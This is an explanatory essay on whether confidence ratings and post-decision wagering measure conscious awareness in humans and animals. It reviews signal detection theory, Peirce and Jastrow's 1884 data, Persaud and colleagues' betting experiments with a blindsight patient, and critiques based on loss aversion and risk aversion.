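# Whether confidence in decisions measures consciousness in animals and humans

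## What confidence and awareness are, and how one is inferred from the other

In the study of decisions, confidence is an estimate of the probability that one's own decision is correct. People can report their confidence in words or on a scale. Animals can't, so researchers have trained monkeys to bet on their answers, given dolphins a way to decline hard trials, and timed how long rats will wait for a reward that depends on a correct choice. Since the 1880s, psychologists have used people's confidence to distinguish conscious from unconscious perception. Some researchers now also treat the animals' behaviour as a measure of awareness that doesn't require language. Critics reply that the behaviour may reflect willingness to bet, learned reward values, or self-monitoring that can occur without conscious experience.

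Suppose an experimenter flashes a square or a diamond on a screen for a few hundredths of a second, then covers it with a mask, a patterned image that makes the shape very hard to see. A volunteer says which shape it was. Over several hundred trials she gets 65% right, where chance would give 50%, yet she says every time that she is only guessing. Information about the shape plainly reached her, since she did better than chance. She may have had faint glimpses of the shape and thought them too poor to count as seeing, or the information may have influenced her answers without her being aware of it at all. Her accuracy is equally consistent with both explanations, so choosing between them requires another kind of data.

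### Awareness, access and type 2 judgments

A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when someone sees red or feels a burn. The philosopher Ned Block distinguishes this from access consciousness, the availability of information for guiding behaviour. Here, awareness means conscious experience of a stimulus or conscious knowledge of a fact, as opposed to information that only guides behaviour.

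Information can guide behaviour without awareness. Neurons in primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, respond differently depending on which eye a stimulus came through. People cannot tell which eye it was, even after weeks of practice. Yet the difference can draw their attention to one spot on a screen, as the philosopher Matthias Michel points out in *Confidence in consciousness research*. So an effect on behaviour does not establish awareness, or even that the person, rather than some part of the visual system, perceived anything.

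The volunteer's choice between square and diamond is a type 1 decision, a decision about the world. A type 2 judgment is a judgment, bet or action that separates one's own correct type 1 decisions from incorrect ones. The standard type 2 judgment is a confidence rating. Another is post-decision wagering, in which the subject stakes a small or large amount on the answer just given. Both count as metacognition, the monitoring or controlling of one's own mental states, though authors disagree about how much self-representation the word implies.

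Many experimenters use visibility ratings, which simply ask the volunteer whether she saw the shape. But a volunteer who saw a flash of colour and no shape can truthfully answer "yes, I saw something". Michel argues that confidence better targets awareness of the shape, because seeing the colour gives the volunteer no reason to trust her answer about it. Experimenters can also compare confidence with whether each decision was right, and look for the same pattern in species that do not talk.

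Neither kind of report measures experience directly. A person must have access to an experience to report it, so a report may track access more than phenomenal consciousness. *Consciousness Under the Spotlight* (Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues, 2024), a review of methods for measuring awareness, finds no consensus on this. Some researchers argue that accuracy is the more direct sign of phenomenal consciousness, and that judgments about one's own perception reflect access.

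### How confidence can come out of the decision itself

Signal detection theory, which statisticians and engineers developed in the early 1950s, is the standard account of decisions from unreliable evidence. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces it with the example of deciding whether someone is walking towards you on a foggy street. The brain combines a faint outline and a sound like footsteps into a single number for the strength of the evidence. The number tends to be higher when someone is there, but it varies with the fog, the light and the nervous system, so an empty street sometimes produces a high number.

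Plotting how often each value of the evidence occurs gives two overlapping bell curves, one for the empty street and one for the street with a person in it. The observer says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off, called the criterion. Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations of the noise. Moving the criterion changes how often the observer says "yes" but does not change d′.

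Raw accuracy depends on both how well people can tell old items from new and how willing they are to say "old". In an example from Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, two people try to recognise faces they studied earlier. One is right about 84% of the old faces and 84% of the new ones. The other is right about 98% of the old faces but only 50% of the new ones, for an average of 74%. Both have a d′ of 2, so they tell old faces from new equally well, and the second person's average is lower only because they are more willing to say "old".

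Suppose the square and the diamond are equally likely, the noise is the same for both, d′ is 1, and the criterion is unbiased, halfway between the peaks. Each peak is then half a standard deviation from the criterion. About 69% of a bell curve falls on the correct side of a line that far from its peak, so the volunteer will be right about 69% of the time.

That figure is an average over trials, and single trials can be much better or worse. If the evidence lands at distance D from the criterion, the shape she chooses is more likely than the other by a factor of e raised to the power d′ × D. Her chance of being right is therefore

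$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d' D}}$$

With d′ = 1 and evidence 0.1 from the criterion, the probability that her answer is correct is about 52%, barely above chance. With evidence 1.5 from the criterion, it is about 82%. The evidence that determines her answer therefore also determines how confident she should be in it.

So a system can compute confidence from the same evidence that drives its decision. It doesn't need a second look at the stimulus, and the arithmetic doesn't require conscious experience.

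The probability that a decision is right depends on the subject's sensitivity (d′) as well as on how far the evidence is from the criterion, and this matters for animals. Evidence 1.5 away from the criterion means an 82% chance of being right when d′ is 1 and a 95% chance when d′ is 2, so a subject estimating that probability must take into account how good its evidence generally is. *Long-term perceptual priors drive confidence bias that favors prior-congruent evidence* compares a model in which people base their confidence on the probability with one in which they use only the distance. As long as sensitivity stays fixed, both models rank the trials in the same order, so a simple test with high and low bets can't distinguish them.

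Subjects can also base their confidence on cues other than the evidence behind the decision. Landy's examples include how jumbled a display looks, how long the subject took to answer, and how well they have been doing lately. A person who bets low after every slow answer will bet fairly well without considering the strength of the evidence.

### Two older tests of unconscious knowledge

The practice of asking people to rate their confidence goes back to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and the psychologist Joseph Jastrow, who wanted to know whether there is a smallest difference between two sensations that a person can detect. *On Small Differences in Sensation*, presented in October 1884, describes their experiments, in which the two men took turns as the subject. The subject rested a fingertip on a converted post-office scale while the other man slightly raised and then lowered the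 pressure, or did the reverse. Shuffled playing cards determined the order. The subject said which order he had felt and rated his confidence from 0 to 3, where 0 meant that "it seemed nonsensical to answer at all".

These are their results for the larger pressure differences:

| Confidence | Peirce, trials | Peirce, errors | Jastrow, trials | Jastrow, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 706 | 38% | 1,123 | 30% |
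| 1 | 282 | 18% | 594 | 16% |
| 2 | 102 | 10% | 196 | 6% |
| 3 | 35 | 3% | 62 | 3% |

Guessing would have produced 50% errors in the top row, where the men felt no preference, but both made far fewer. Both also made fewer errors as their confidence rose. Peirce and Jastrow proposed that the average confidence mark was proportional to the logarithm of the odds of being right. In signal detection theory the log odds equal d′ × D, so their formula comes close to the later idea of confidence as distance from a criterion.

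Psychologists later turned the two patterns in the table into two tests, which Dienes (2004) describes in *Assumptions of Subjective Measures of Unconscious Mental States*. Under the guessing criterion, people have unconscious knowledge if they perform above chance while claiming to guess. Under the zero-correlation criterion, knowledge is unconscious if confidence is unrelated to accuracy, so that people are as sure of their wrong answers as of the right ones.

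In a well-known 1984 use of the guessing criterion, Jim Cheesman and Philip Merikle showed participants one of four masked colour words and shortened the gap before the mask until participants estimated their own accuracy at chance, 25%. Their actual accuracy was 66%. Blindsight meets the same criterion. Patients with blindsight have damage to primary visual cortex and can discriminate visual stimuli at above-chance rates without reporting any visual experience. Some approach 100% accuracy on stimuli they say they cannot see. Most researchers in the field take blindsight to be unconscious perception, though the philosopher Ian Phillips disputes this.

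Researchers have used the zero-correlation criterion more in studies of learning. In *Unconscious Knowledge of Artificial Grammars Is Applied Strategically* (Dienes, Altmann and colleagues, 1995), people studied strings of letters that followed hidden rules, then sorted new strings by whether they obeyed the rules. They sorted well above chance even when they believed they were literally guessing. Under some conditions, they were just as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

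The two tests can give different results on the same data. Peirce and Jastrow's table shows unconscious knowledge by the guessing criterion (62% and 70% correct at zero confidence) and conscious knowledge by the zero-correlation criterion, since errors fall as confidence rises. Dienes considers these results compatible, because a person can rely on conscious knowledge in some trials and unconscious knowledge in others. On this view, an experimenter needs both tests, since a little conscious knowledge is enough to produce a correlation and hide any unconscious knowledge that is also present.

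The bigger worry is that people may change what they count as a guess. When Jastrow moved on to smaller pressure differences, he rated his confidence zero on 93% of trials, up from 57%, even though practice had sharpened his judgment. Peirce and Jastrow thought this was because he no longer had the largest difference fresh in memory for comparison. Whatever the cause, he was now giving zeros to sensations he might earlier have rated 1. The zero-correlation criterion has a different weakness. If people use the scale inconsistently, the relation between confidence and accuracy becomes weaker, and a small experiment may miss it.

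Dienes answers part of this by assuming the philosopher David Rosenthal's higher-order thought theory, which holds that a mental state is conscious only when the person has a thought about being in it, such as "I see that the word is red". On this theory, a person who is slow to form such thoughts is less conscious of the word, so a low rating is accurate. The measurement is wrong only when the person has the thought and the rating misstates it. This will not reassure anyone who rejects higher-order theories and thinks a person can have an experience while sincerely denying it.

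### Four premises between confidence and awareness

To get from a subject's bets, refusals or waiting times to the conclusion that the subject is aware of something, one needs four premises:

1. The behaviour varies with the accuracy of the subject's decisions.
2. It does so because the subject uses an internal estimate of being right.
3. That estimate tracks accuracy well only, or mainly, when the information behind the decision is conscious.
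4. What premise 3 asserts about people is also true of the subject tested.

Experimenters can settle premise 1 case by case, by counting. Premise 2 is harder, because an animal might decline a trial just because similar-looking stimuli have rarely led to a reward. Premise 3 connects a fact about information to a fact about experience, and the spreadsheet shows why it needs separate support. The mathematics of confidence doesn't require consciousness, so that support has to come from how humans happen to work. Even if humans do work that way, we still need premise 4 to conclude anything about a monkey. For an adult human, premise 4 can more or less be assumed.

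*Gambling on the unconscious* (Dienes and Seth, 2009) applies the two older tests to rhesus monkeys that bet tokens on their answers. The monkeys were more accurate when they bet more, which counts as conscious knowledge by the zero-correlation criterion. They still beat chance on their lowest bets, which counts as unconscious knowledge by the guessing criterion. Dienes and Seth note that both conclusions hold only if one accepts that betting indicates awareness of knowing. That single condition contains premises 2, 3 and 4, which makes them easy to overlook.

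The inference from confidence to awareness can have a strong or a weak conclusion, and the strong one needs stronger premises. The strong conclusion is that confidence behaviour measures awareness, so that a good score shows that the subject is aware and a poor score shows that it is unaware or less aware. The weak conclusion is that the behaviour is only some evidence of awareness.

Michel defends something close to the strong reading for people, with caveats that show how demanding that reading is. The defence relies on a version of premise 3 called Consciousness-Selectivity, which holds that people judge their decisions less efficiently when the perception behind them is unconscious. Researchers measure that efficiency with the M-ratio, which compares a person's actual type 2 performance with the best that the type 1 evidence allows. If Consciousness-Selectivity is true, confidence is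 a valid measure of consciousness, in the sense that a thermometer reading 14 degrees too high still measures temperature. For confidence to be an accurate measure too, people would have to judge their conscious perceptions perfectly, have every conscious perception available for judgment, and never consciously see things that are not there. Michel grants that real people fail at least the first and last of these conditions, and concludes that confidence works well enough only where the experimenter has removed or matched the other causes of poor judgment. This limit matters most for poor scores, since a subject could see a stimulus vividly and still be bad at judging its own answers.

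For the weak reading, the "mainly" in premise 3 is enough. It requires only that good confidence behaviour be more likely from an aware subject than from an unaware one. Suppose, for illustration, that it is three times as likely, and that an observer initially gives a 20% chance that an animal was aware of the stimulus. After seeing the behaviour, the observer should raise that estimate to about 43%, a considerable increase that still doesn't establish whether the animal was aware. If an unaware subject were just as likely to produce the behaviour, the estimate should stay at 20%.

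## The claim that betting on a decision measures awareness

The best-known argument for the strong conclusion comes from Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey's 2007 paper, *Post-decision wagering objectively measures awareness*. In post-decision wagering, a person bets on a decision she has made, and she wins her stake if the decision was right and loses it if it was wrong. If she knows she is right, she should bet high. Persaud and his colleagues concluded that if someone is right much more often than chance but fails to bet high on her correct answers, she doesn't know she is right, and the knowledge behind her answers is unconscious.

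"Post-decision wagering objectively measures awareness" reports experiments in which a man with blindsight, volunteers who had learned an artificial grammar, and volunteers playing a card game bet on their own decisions. In all three experiments, participants made good decisions but bet poorly on them.

### Why money

Psychologists could already ask people what they knew or have them rate their confidence. Persaud (2009), in *Post-decision wagering*, argues that people describing their own knowledge tend to leave things out because they are unsure of it, can't put it into words, or are embarrassed to say something that may be false. He says a confidence scale avoids most of this problem but gives people no reason to use it carefully. The opening of the 2007 paper, reproduced in Bownds (2007), *Objective measurement of awareness*, criticizes ratings for the same reason and proposes a method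 in which "people are offered cash rewards for revealing conscious knowledge".

Persaud also complains that people can mean different things by an 8 out of 10 for confidence, and that "aware" and "conscious" are even more ambiguous. He cites an amnesic patient whom the psychologist Édouard Claparède described in 1911. Claparède had pricked her with a pin hidden in his hand. Afterwards she pulled her hand away whenever she saw him, but denied remembering any pin. Only when he kept asking why did she remark that you never know who might have a pin in his hand. If he had stopped at the first question, he would have recorded no awareness. A bettor only has to understand how to bet, although Persaud grants that different ways of setting up the bets might also produce different answers.

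The case for reading a low bet as ignorance depends on some arithmetic. If the chance of being right is p and the stake is S, the average winnings are

$$pS - (1-p)S = (2p-1)S$$

The expected gain from a bet is positive whenever p, the probability of being right, is above one half, so even slight confidence makes the larger stake the better one. At 55% confidence, a £2 bet earns 20p on average and a £1 bet earns 10p. Dienes and Seth point out that a low bet therefore implies the person thinks she knows nothing. They also doubt that people grasp this intuitively, and I'd guess most readers needed the formula to see it.

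Someone who is purely guessing has a 50% chance of being right, so both bets are worth nothing on average and she has no financial reason to prefer the low one. Someone with some confidence may still bet low because she dislikes losing money more than she likes winning it. Ferraioli, Ventre and Aranyi (2015), in *A Mechanism Design Approach to Measure Awareness*, proved that the bets distinguish aware from unaware subjects if and only if the subject maximises expected winnings, weighs gains and losses equally, and has no prior hunch about the next trial.

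### What "objective" meant

Psychologists usually call accuracy an objective measure of awareness, and verbal reports and confidence ratings subjective ones. By that usage a bet is subjective, because it depends on what the bettor thinks of her own answer, and *Know thyself* (Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans, 2010) classes it that way. Persaud and his colleagues call betting objective in a different sense. The bettor makes no statement about her own mind, so the experimenter has no words to interpret, and she loses money if she hides what she knows.

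In Scientific American's *Consciousness May Be a Sure Bet*, Persaud complained that confidence ratings force people to introspect, so that "you are seeing if they're aware of their awareness", and claimed that bets measure awareness directly. This is hard to accept, because a person has to judge how likely she is to be right both when she decides how much to stake and when she rates her confidence. Money may make her judge more carefully, but she still has to introspect. The neuroscientist Anil Seth objected more broadly that no behaviour measures consciousness directly.

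Researchers had also used betting before 2007. In 2001, Craig Kunimoto, Jeff Miller and Harold Pashler asked healthy people to tell apart stimuli that were hard to see, and to bet small amounts on their answers. The results fitted the idea that people can do such a task without being aware of the stimuli. They summarised confidence in a score, a′, which they meant to be unaffected by how readily a person gives a high confidence rating. Calculations by Evans and Azzopardi, in *Evaluation of a 'bias-free' measure of awareness*, suggested that this tendency can change the score.

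Ted Ruffman and colleagues, also in 2001, had a better reason to use bets, because they were studying three-year-olds, who may not understand words for confidence. The children heard stories in which a character had a false belief, and predicted where the character would go. Many gave the wrong answer aloud while looking at the right place. To test whether these children half-knew the right answer, the experimenters gave them ten counters to distribute among the possible places, and later exchanged the counters for stickers. The children tended to bet heavily on their wrong spoken answers. They could bet sensibly when the odds were clear, so Ruffman's group had reason to think that the knowledge guiding their eyes was unconscious.

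### Bets in blindsight

Persaud and his colleagues' first subject was GY, a patient who has lost almost all of the primary visual cortex on one side of his brain. He reports no visual experience of stationary stimuli in the right half of his visual field. On each trial, the experimenters showed either a small, faint patch of stripes there or nothing, and GY said which. He then bet either 50p or £1, according to Scientific American's *Put Your Money Where Your Mind Is*. He learned his results and winnings only at the end.

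GY was right on 70% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. He bet high on 48% of the trials he got right. Persaud and his colleagues took this as evidence that he was unaware, since they considered 48% no better than a chance rate of 50% (Fleming and Dolan, 2010, *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*).

That comparison is weaker than it looks. A cautious person who bets high only on a few trials, and is always right when she does, would score far below 50% and yet know very well when she was right. What matters is whether GY bet high more often after correct answers than after wrong ones. Pasquali and colleagues reprint counts that settle this for a second task, in which he had to say where a stimulus was. From those counts and the matching ones for the grammar experiment, one can work out the following:

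| Condition | Correct answers | High bets after correct answers | High bets after wrong answers | Accuracy when betting low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GY, faint stimuli | 74% | 16% | 23% | 76% |
| GY, visible stimuli | 90% | 80% | 20% | 69% |
| Grammar, rules not explained | 81% | 45% | 33% | 77% |
| Grammar, rules explained | 73% | 73% | 27% | 51% |

With faint stimuli, GY's bets were useless as a guide to his accuracy. He bet high slightly more often when he was wrong than when he was right. At stakes of 50p and £1, he would have won £27 per hundred trials, compared with £48 if he had always bet high. With stimuli strong enough for him to see, he would have won £75, compared with £80 for always betting high.

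I find this contrast much more persuasive than the 48%. The same man bet under the same rules in both conditions, so a general dislike of gambling can't be the whole explanation. But the visible stimuli were also easier, so part of the improvement may have come just from stronger evidence. Persaud, Davidson and colleagues later went back to GY with that problem in mind, in *Awareness-related activity in prefrontal and parietal cortices in blindsight*.

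GY may also have been partly aware. *Absence of advantageous wagering does not mean that awareness is fully abolished* (2010) criticises the chi-square test that Persaud and his colleagues used for being unable to accommodate a partial link between bets and accuracy. A reanalysis with log-linear models, which can accommodate such a link, found compelling evidence that GY was partly aware of being correct. The location counts for faint stimuli don't show this by themselves.

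### Bets on an artificial grammar

In the grammar experiment, volunteers sorted letter strings by hidden rules, a kind of task that Dienes, Altmann and colleagues had used in 1995. The experiment added a bet of £1 or £2 on each judgment.

Participants classified 81% of the strings correctly. *Betting on Consciousness*, by Dobbs, Koch and Preuschoff, reports that they bet high after 45% of their correct answers and 32% of their wrong ones. The reprinted counts give 45% and 33%, a difference that rounding could explain.

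These people's high bets were correct about 85% of the time and their low bets 77%, a gap that Dienes and Seth put at 8 percentage points. They therefore had some conscious knowledge by the zero-correlation criterion. If a low bet really means a guess, they also had a good deal of unconscious knowledge by the guessing criterion.

Persaud and his colleagues then explained the rules. This would normally have raised accuracy too, so they showed each string for less time to hold accuracy down. Betting improved sharply, with high bets now following 73% of correct answers and 27% of wrong ones, according to figures that Pasquali and colleagues estimated from a graph. Before the explanation, people were right on 77% of the answers they bet low on (last column of the table). Afterwards they were right on 51%, the rate expected from guessing, so once they knew the rules, they bet low only when they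 were guessing.

Overall accuracy was lower in this condition than before, 73% against 81%, so better performance can't explain the better bets. This is good evidence that bets depend on something besides how much information reaches the decision. It is less certain that they depend on awareness, because an explicit rule also makes an answer easier to check. Someone who knows that a T can never follow an X, for example, can be sure that a string is illegal. Someone relying on a vague sense of familiarity can't check her answers this way, so she might bet badly even if she were fully conscious of the feeling.

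### Bets in a card game

The third experiment used the Iowa gambling task, in which players draw cards from four decks. Some decks pay large rewards but lose money overall because of larger penalties, while others pay smaller rewards but make money overall. Players usually come to prefer the good decks, but researchers disagreed about whether they know why. In 1997, Antoine Bechara and colleagues asked players open-ended questions and concluded that people start making good choices before they know the good strategy. In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked more quantitative questions and concluded that players do know the good strategy when they make those choices.

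Persaud and his colleagues had players bet the equivalent of about $20 or $40 in pretend money before turning over each card. Players came to prefer the good decks, but usually turned over at least 30 more cards from them before they began to bet aggressively. In another version, the experimenters stopped every tenth trial to ask what players knew, including how much they expected to win on average from ten cards of a given deck. Players chose decks about as well as before, but the delay between preferring the good decks and betting aggressively disappeared.

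Persaud took this to explain the earlier disagreement. Detailed questions make people more aware of the strategy, so researchers who ask them find awareness that the questions helped to create. This explanation supports his view that a measure of awareness should avoid questions. But the questions may have given players new knowledge as well as access to old knowledge. A player who has to estimate the average winnings from a deck may work them out for the first time, and that estimate is what she needs to bet.

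Pasquali and colleagues point out another weakness in the card game. Each card shows the player at once whether her bet won, so she can learn to bet well from wins and losses, as she learned to choose decks, and perhaps just as unconsciously. GY had no such feedback. *The role of risk aversion in non-conscious decision making* describes a later version in which the decks' payoffs changed after players had repeatedly chosen a good one. Players again bet low while choosing well, which the paper notes could also result from an aversion to risk.

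### From bad bets to good ones

*Nature Neuroscience* published the experiments with an enthusiastic commentary, *Betting the house on consciousness*, by Koch and Preuschoff (2007). They wrote that asking people about their awareness of a stimulus disturbs that awareness, and that betting can solve the problem. Persaud had talked of measuring awareness directly, but Koch and Preuschoff liked the method partly because it was more *indirect* than introspection, as well as more natural (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Wagering vs. lab introspection*, 2007). Christof Koch had proposed with Francis Crick in 1995 that the ability to plan is one of the main evolutionary advantages of consciousness. A bettor has to work out expected gains and choose the better option, so Koch and Preuschoff saw in the results a "close and intimate connection" between betting and awareness.

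Persaud and his colleagues relied on the rule that people who are aware of being right will bet high. If the rule holds, someone who is right but doesn't bet high is unaware of being right. But it doesn't follow that someone who bets well is aware, just as it doesn't follow from measles causing a rash that a given rash is measles. Inferring that a monkey is aware from its good bets requires a different rule, that a subject unaware of being right *can't* bet well. The experiments hardly tested this second rule.

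GY's results give that second rule some support, since he denied seeing the faint stimuli and bet badly on them. The grammar experiment gives a little more. But GY and the participants in that experiment were adults who understood the bets from the start and had no chance to improve them through feedback. Nobody can explain a bet to a monkey, so it has to learn from rewards what the bets do. Pasquali and colleagues thought good betting might develop without awareness in that situation. Dienes and Seth similarly concede that animals, and perhaps people, could learn implicitly to bet well in their own gambling tasks, and they point out that simple learning algorithms can already do this without being conscious.

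GY's figures also give a rough idea of how strong the evidence from a high bet might be. In the location task he bet high on 74% of trials with visible stimuli and 18% of trials with faint ones, a ratio of about four to one. If both kinds of trial were equally common and an observer knew only that GY had bet high, the observer should be about 80% sure that GY could see the stimulus. We can calculate this for GY because he could tell the experimenters what he saw, which a monkey can't do. Any such ratio for a monkey has to rest on an argument that its bets relate to its experience as ours do.

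## Separating what people know from how readily they bet

Someone with a 70% chance of being right wins 40p on average by betting £1 and 20p by betting 50p. Reading a low bet as ignorance assumes that she cares only about these averages. But most people dislike losing a sum of money more than they like winning it, which economists call loss aversion. A loss-averse person can sensibly bet low on an answer she knows is probably right.

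### How a dislike of losing can look like ignorance

Suppose that losing a pound feels λ times as bad as winning a pound feels good. If p is the chance of being right and S is the stake, a bet is worth

$$pS - \lambda(1-p)S$$

to the person making it. This is positive only if p is greater than λ/(1 + λ), and only then does a larger stake make her better off. If λ is 1, the cut-off is 50%. If λ is 2.74, the average that Fleming and Dolan found in their volunteers, the cut-off is about 73%.

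A person with that λ and a 70% chance of being right is just short of the confidence she would need to bet £1. Her 70% chance of winning £1 is worth 70p to her, but her 30% chance of losing £1 feels like losing 82p, so the bet feels like losing 12p overall. Betting 50p feels like losing 6p. She has to place one of the two bets, so she places the smaller one and earns less on average than she would by betting £1.

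Aaron Schurger and Shlomi Sher raised loss aversion as an objection to the 2007 experiments. As Persaud summarises it, loss aversion, unlike expected winnings, can explain why a person who believes she is guessing would bet low. But it explains a low bet from someone who is fairly sure of her answer just as well, so an experimenter who sees only the bet can't tell the two people apart. Schurger and Sher suggested that, instead of placing high or low stakes, participants choose whether the payout depends on their answer being correct or on a coin flip.

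Clifford, Arabzadeh and Harris challenged the conclusion that GY, the blindsight patient, bet poorly because he was unaware of being right. They reasoned that if his poor betting proved this lack of awareness, no one who based both decisions and bets on the same sensory evidence could have bet as he did. But their signal detection model, in which the same evidence determined both, reproduced his behaviour.

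A signal detection calculation shows how this can happen. It assumes four observers who are right 70% of the time (a d′ of about 1.05). Each knows on every trial exactly how likely her answer is to be right, and bets high whenever that chance exceeds her cut-off. They differ only in λ, and the last three have the lowest, average and highest values that Fleming and Dolan found.

| λ | Chance of being right needed for a high bet | High bets after correct answers | High bets after wrong answers |
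|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.94 | 66% | 65% | 41% |
| 2.74 | 73% | 47% | 23% |
| 4.53 | 82% | 26% | 8% |

The observer with average loss aversion bets high after 47% of her correct answers. That almost matches GY's 48% in the detection task, where he, like her, was right 70% of the time. So an observer who knew everything about the strength of her own evidence could have produced his score. The first observer in the table bets high every time, as she should to maximise her winnings, so her bets don't reveal which answers she was surer of.

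Persaud replied that post-decision wagering makes no assumption about what information people use for their bets. If GY used the same information for his decisions and his bets, he used it profitably in one case and unprofitably in the other, and "it is difficult to explain this without positing a lack of awareness". The table explains the 48% without positing one, since money at stake can make a person act differently on the same information. The reply is stronger for the task in which GY had to say where a faint stimulus was. He bet high slightly more often when he was wrong, which loss aversion alone wouldn't produce, since all three loss-averse observers bet high more often when they are right.

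Persaud also grants that people value money differently, and proposes controlling for this with experiments on the same person. GY's bets on visible stimuli were such a control. It works if his λ stayed the same and he used his evidence equally well in both conditions, but we can't confirm either from the bets themselves.

The conclusion also depends on the statistical test. Szczepanowski reanalyzed GY's bets with log-linear models in *Absence of advantageous wagering does not mean that awareness is fully abolished*, and the conclusion changed from unaware to partly aware. These models treat the logarithm of the count in each cell of a table, such as correct answers with high bets, as a sum of separate contributions. One contribution can represent a general reluctance to bet high, and another the link between betting and accuracy.

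### Raising the stakes

If loss aversion affects bets, an experimenter should be able to change how often people bet high without changing what they see. Fleming and Dolan tried this in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*. In each trial, thirteen volunteers saw four letters followed by a mask, decided whether the letters formed a word, and bet on their answer. The low bet was always 50p, while the high bet was £1, £2, £5 or £10, depending on the block of trials. Each volunteer completed 2,880 trials over two days.

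The experimenters first found the display time at which each volunteer answered correctly on 79% of trials. They then showed the strings for 100%, 80% or 50% of that time, in random order. To make £10 bets affordable, they paid out on only one randomly chosen trial per block. The volunteers knew this, and knew that a wrong answer on that trial would cost them their stake.

As the high stake rose, people bet high less often after correct answers, even when the strings were easiest to see. Their d′ for telling words from non-words did not change. Across all display times, the share of bad bets (low after a correct answer or high after a wrong one) was 34% when the high stake was £1 and 45% when it was £10. An experimenter who counted high bets after correct answers, as Persaud and his colleagues did with GY, would have concluded that people became less aware of the strings as the stake rose.

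The formula above can't explain this result by itself. The stake S multiplies both the gain and the loss, so it cancels out, and the cut-off is the same for £1 as for £10. Fleming and Dolan's model therefore also makes each extra pound matter less than the one before, and this effect is stronger for gains than for losses. Suppose, for illustration, that a win of V pounds feels like V^0.8 and a loss like λV^0.9. Going from £1 to £10 then multiplies the felt gain by 6.3 and the felt loss by 7.9, so the bettor needs to be surer of her answer. The 73% cut-off is only approximate, because its λ of 2.74 comes from this model rather than from the formula above.

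The model fitted much better with λ than without it, even after a penalty for the extra parameter. It also predicted that larger stakes would make people more cautious without making their bets worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. That held for the two longer display times. For the faintest strings, however, betting sensitivity fell from 0.91 with a £1 high stake to 0.50 with a £10 one. With the larger stake, the volunteers could read these strings just as well but were worse at knowing when they had read them correctly.

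The prospect of losing £10 may have distracted people from judging their own performance, but one might expect distraction to impair their reading too, and their reading did not suffer. Fleming and Dolan left the cause open. The evidence that people judged their answers less well is weaker than the evidence that they became more cautious. It depends on a test for a steady downward trend at the shortest display time, because the general test for an interaction between stake and display time was not significant. Still, if large stakes do make people worse at judging their answers, correcting for caution will not recover what they knew.

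### Sweets, words and cards

A more basic question is whether experimenters can learn anything from people's bets that they couldn't learn by asking. Dienes and Seth compared the two methods with 70 students at the University of Sussex, using the artificial grammar task. Forty students started with ten sweets and bet one or two on each answer. The other thirty said whether they were guessing, meaning they might as well have flipped a coin, or were sure to some degree. The bettors didn't learn what they had won until the end.

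| | Bets | Verbal confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 65% | 67% |
| Low bets, or "guessing" | 63% | 46% |
| Accuracy gap between high and low confidence | 10.5 points | 15.2 points |

The accuracy gap was larger for words than for bets, though not significantly so. The data ruled out an advantage for betting of more than about 2 percentage points, so betting sweets didn't reveal conscious knowledge that the verbal question had missed. The gap was no larger with money. It was 8 points in Persaud and colleagues' grammar experiment, where the stakes were £1 and £2, which suggests that the low value of sweets doesn't explain the result.

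The bettors were also more reluctant to express confidence. To see whether attitudes to risk contributed, Dienes and Seth asked the last 50 students what they would pay for a one-in-ten chance of £10, and then of £100. Someone who considered only the average payoff would pay up to £1 and £10. Offering less shows risk aversion, a preference for a safer option even when it pays less on average.

Among the 30 bettors who answered, those who were more risk-averse appeared to have less conscious knowledge, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlation was not significant among the 20 students who had rated their confidence in words. Both groups were small, but the two correlations differed significantly.

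Dienes and Seth found that risk-averse students were less accurate when they bet high. Caution alone should have the opposite effect. In the table of imaginary observers, the more loss-averse a person is, the more often her high bets are right, because she saves them for her best evidence. Dienes and Seth suggested that risk-averse people may be most anxious when they bet high. Their finding and the drop for faint strings in Fleming and Dolan's experiment suggest that a risk of losing may impair people's judgments as well as make them cautious.

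To solve this problem, Dienes and Seth removed the losses in a further experiment with 30 students, using a version of the choice that Schurger and Sher had proposed. After classifying a string, each student shuffled two face-down cards, one marked "SWEET" and one marked "NO SWEET", and picked one. She then bet on either her classification or the card. She won a sweet if she bet on her classification and it was correct, or if she bet on the card and it was marked "SWEET". Otherwise she neither won nor lost anything.

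A student wins a sweet with probability p if she bets on her classification, and with probability one half if she bets on the card. If she likes sweets, she should bet on her classification whenever p is above one half, whatever her λ, because she can't lose anything. The method also gives "guessing" a concrete meaning, since a student who prefers the card is treating her answer as no better than chance.

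The students bet on the card 28% of the time, far less often than the earlier groups had bet low or said they were guessing. When they did, their classifications were right 58% of the time, compared with 75% when they backed their own answer. The guessing criterion therefore again indicated some unconscious knowledge, even though the experimenters had removed the most obvious reasons for a falsely low bet. Dienes and Seth told students to choose the card if they had no preference, so that indifference would count as guessing. A student who ignored this and backed her own answers out of habit would have looked more confident than she was.

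Dienes and Seth report that risk aversion had almost no correlation with performance on this task (0.04), and that they could rule out any correlation above 0.11. That margin is far too narrow for a sample of 30 people, which would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.3 and 0.4. The better reason to trust no-loss gambling is that participants have nothing to lose. Changing the cards could also make the task more fine-grained. If two out of three cards win, for example, a student should bet on her own answer only if she is at least two-thirds sure of it.

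Another approach is to measure each person's attitude to risk and subtract its effect. Wang and colleagues attempted this with 36 students in *The role of risk aversion in non-conscious decision making*. In one task, the students learned from experience which card decks were good, and bet $25 or $50 of play money on each choice. In the other, the screen showed how likely a deck was to be good, so their bets reflected only their attitude to risk. Wang and colleagues then calculated what an ideal learner would believe after each card, and predicted how a student with those beliefs and the measured attitude to risk would bet.

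The students bet high less often than predicted. In one version, they always bet high when the screen showed a 70% chance that the deck was good. When they had to learn this for themselves, they bet high less than 65% of the time when an ideal learner would have been 70% sure. Risk aversion, as measured in the explicit task, therefore didn't explain all of their low bets. Wang and colleagues concluded that people can choose well without being fully aware of why.

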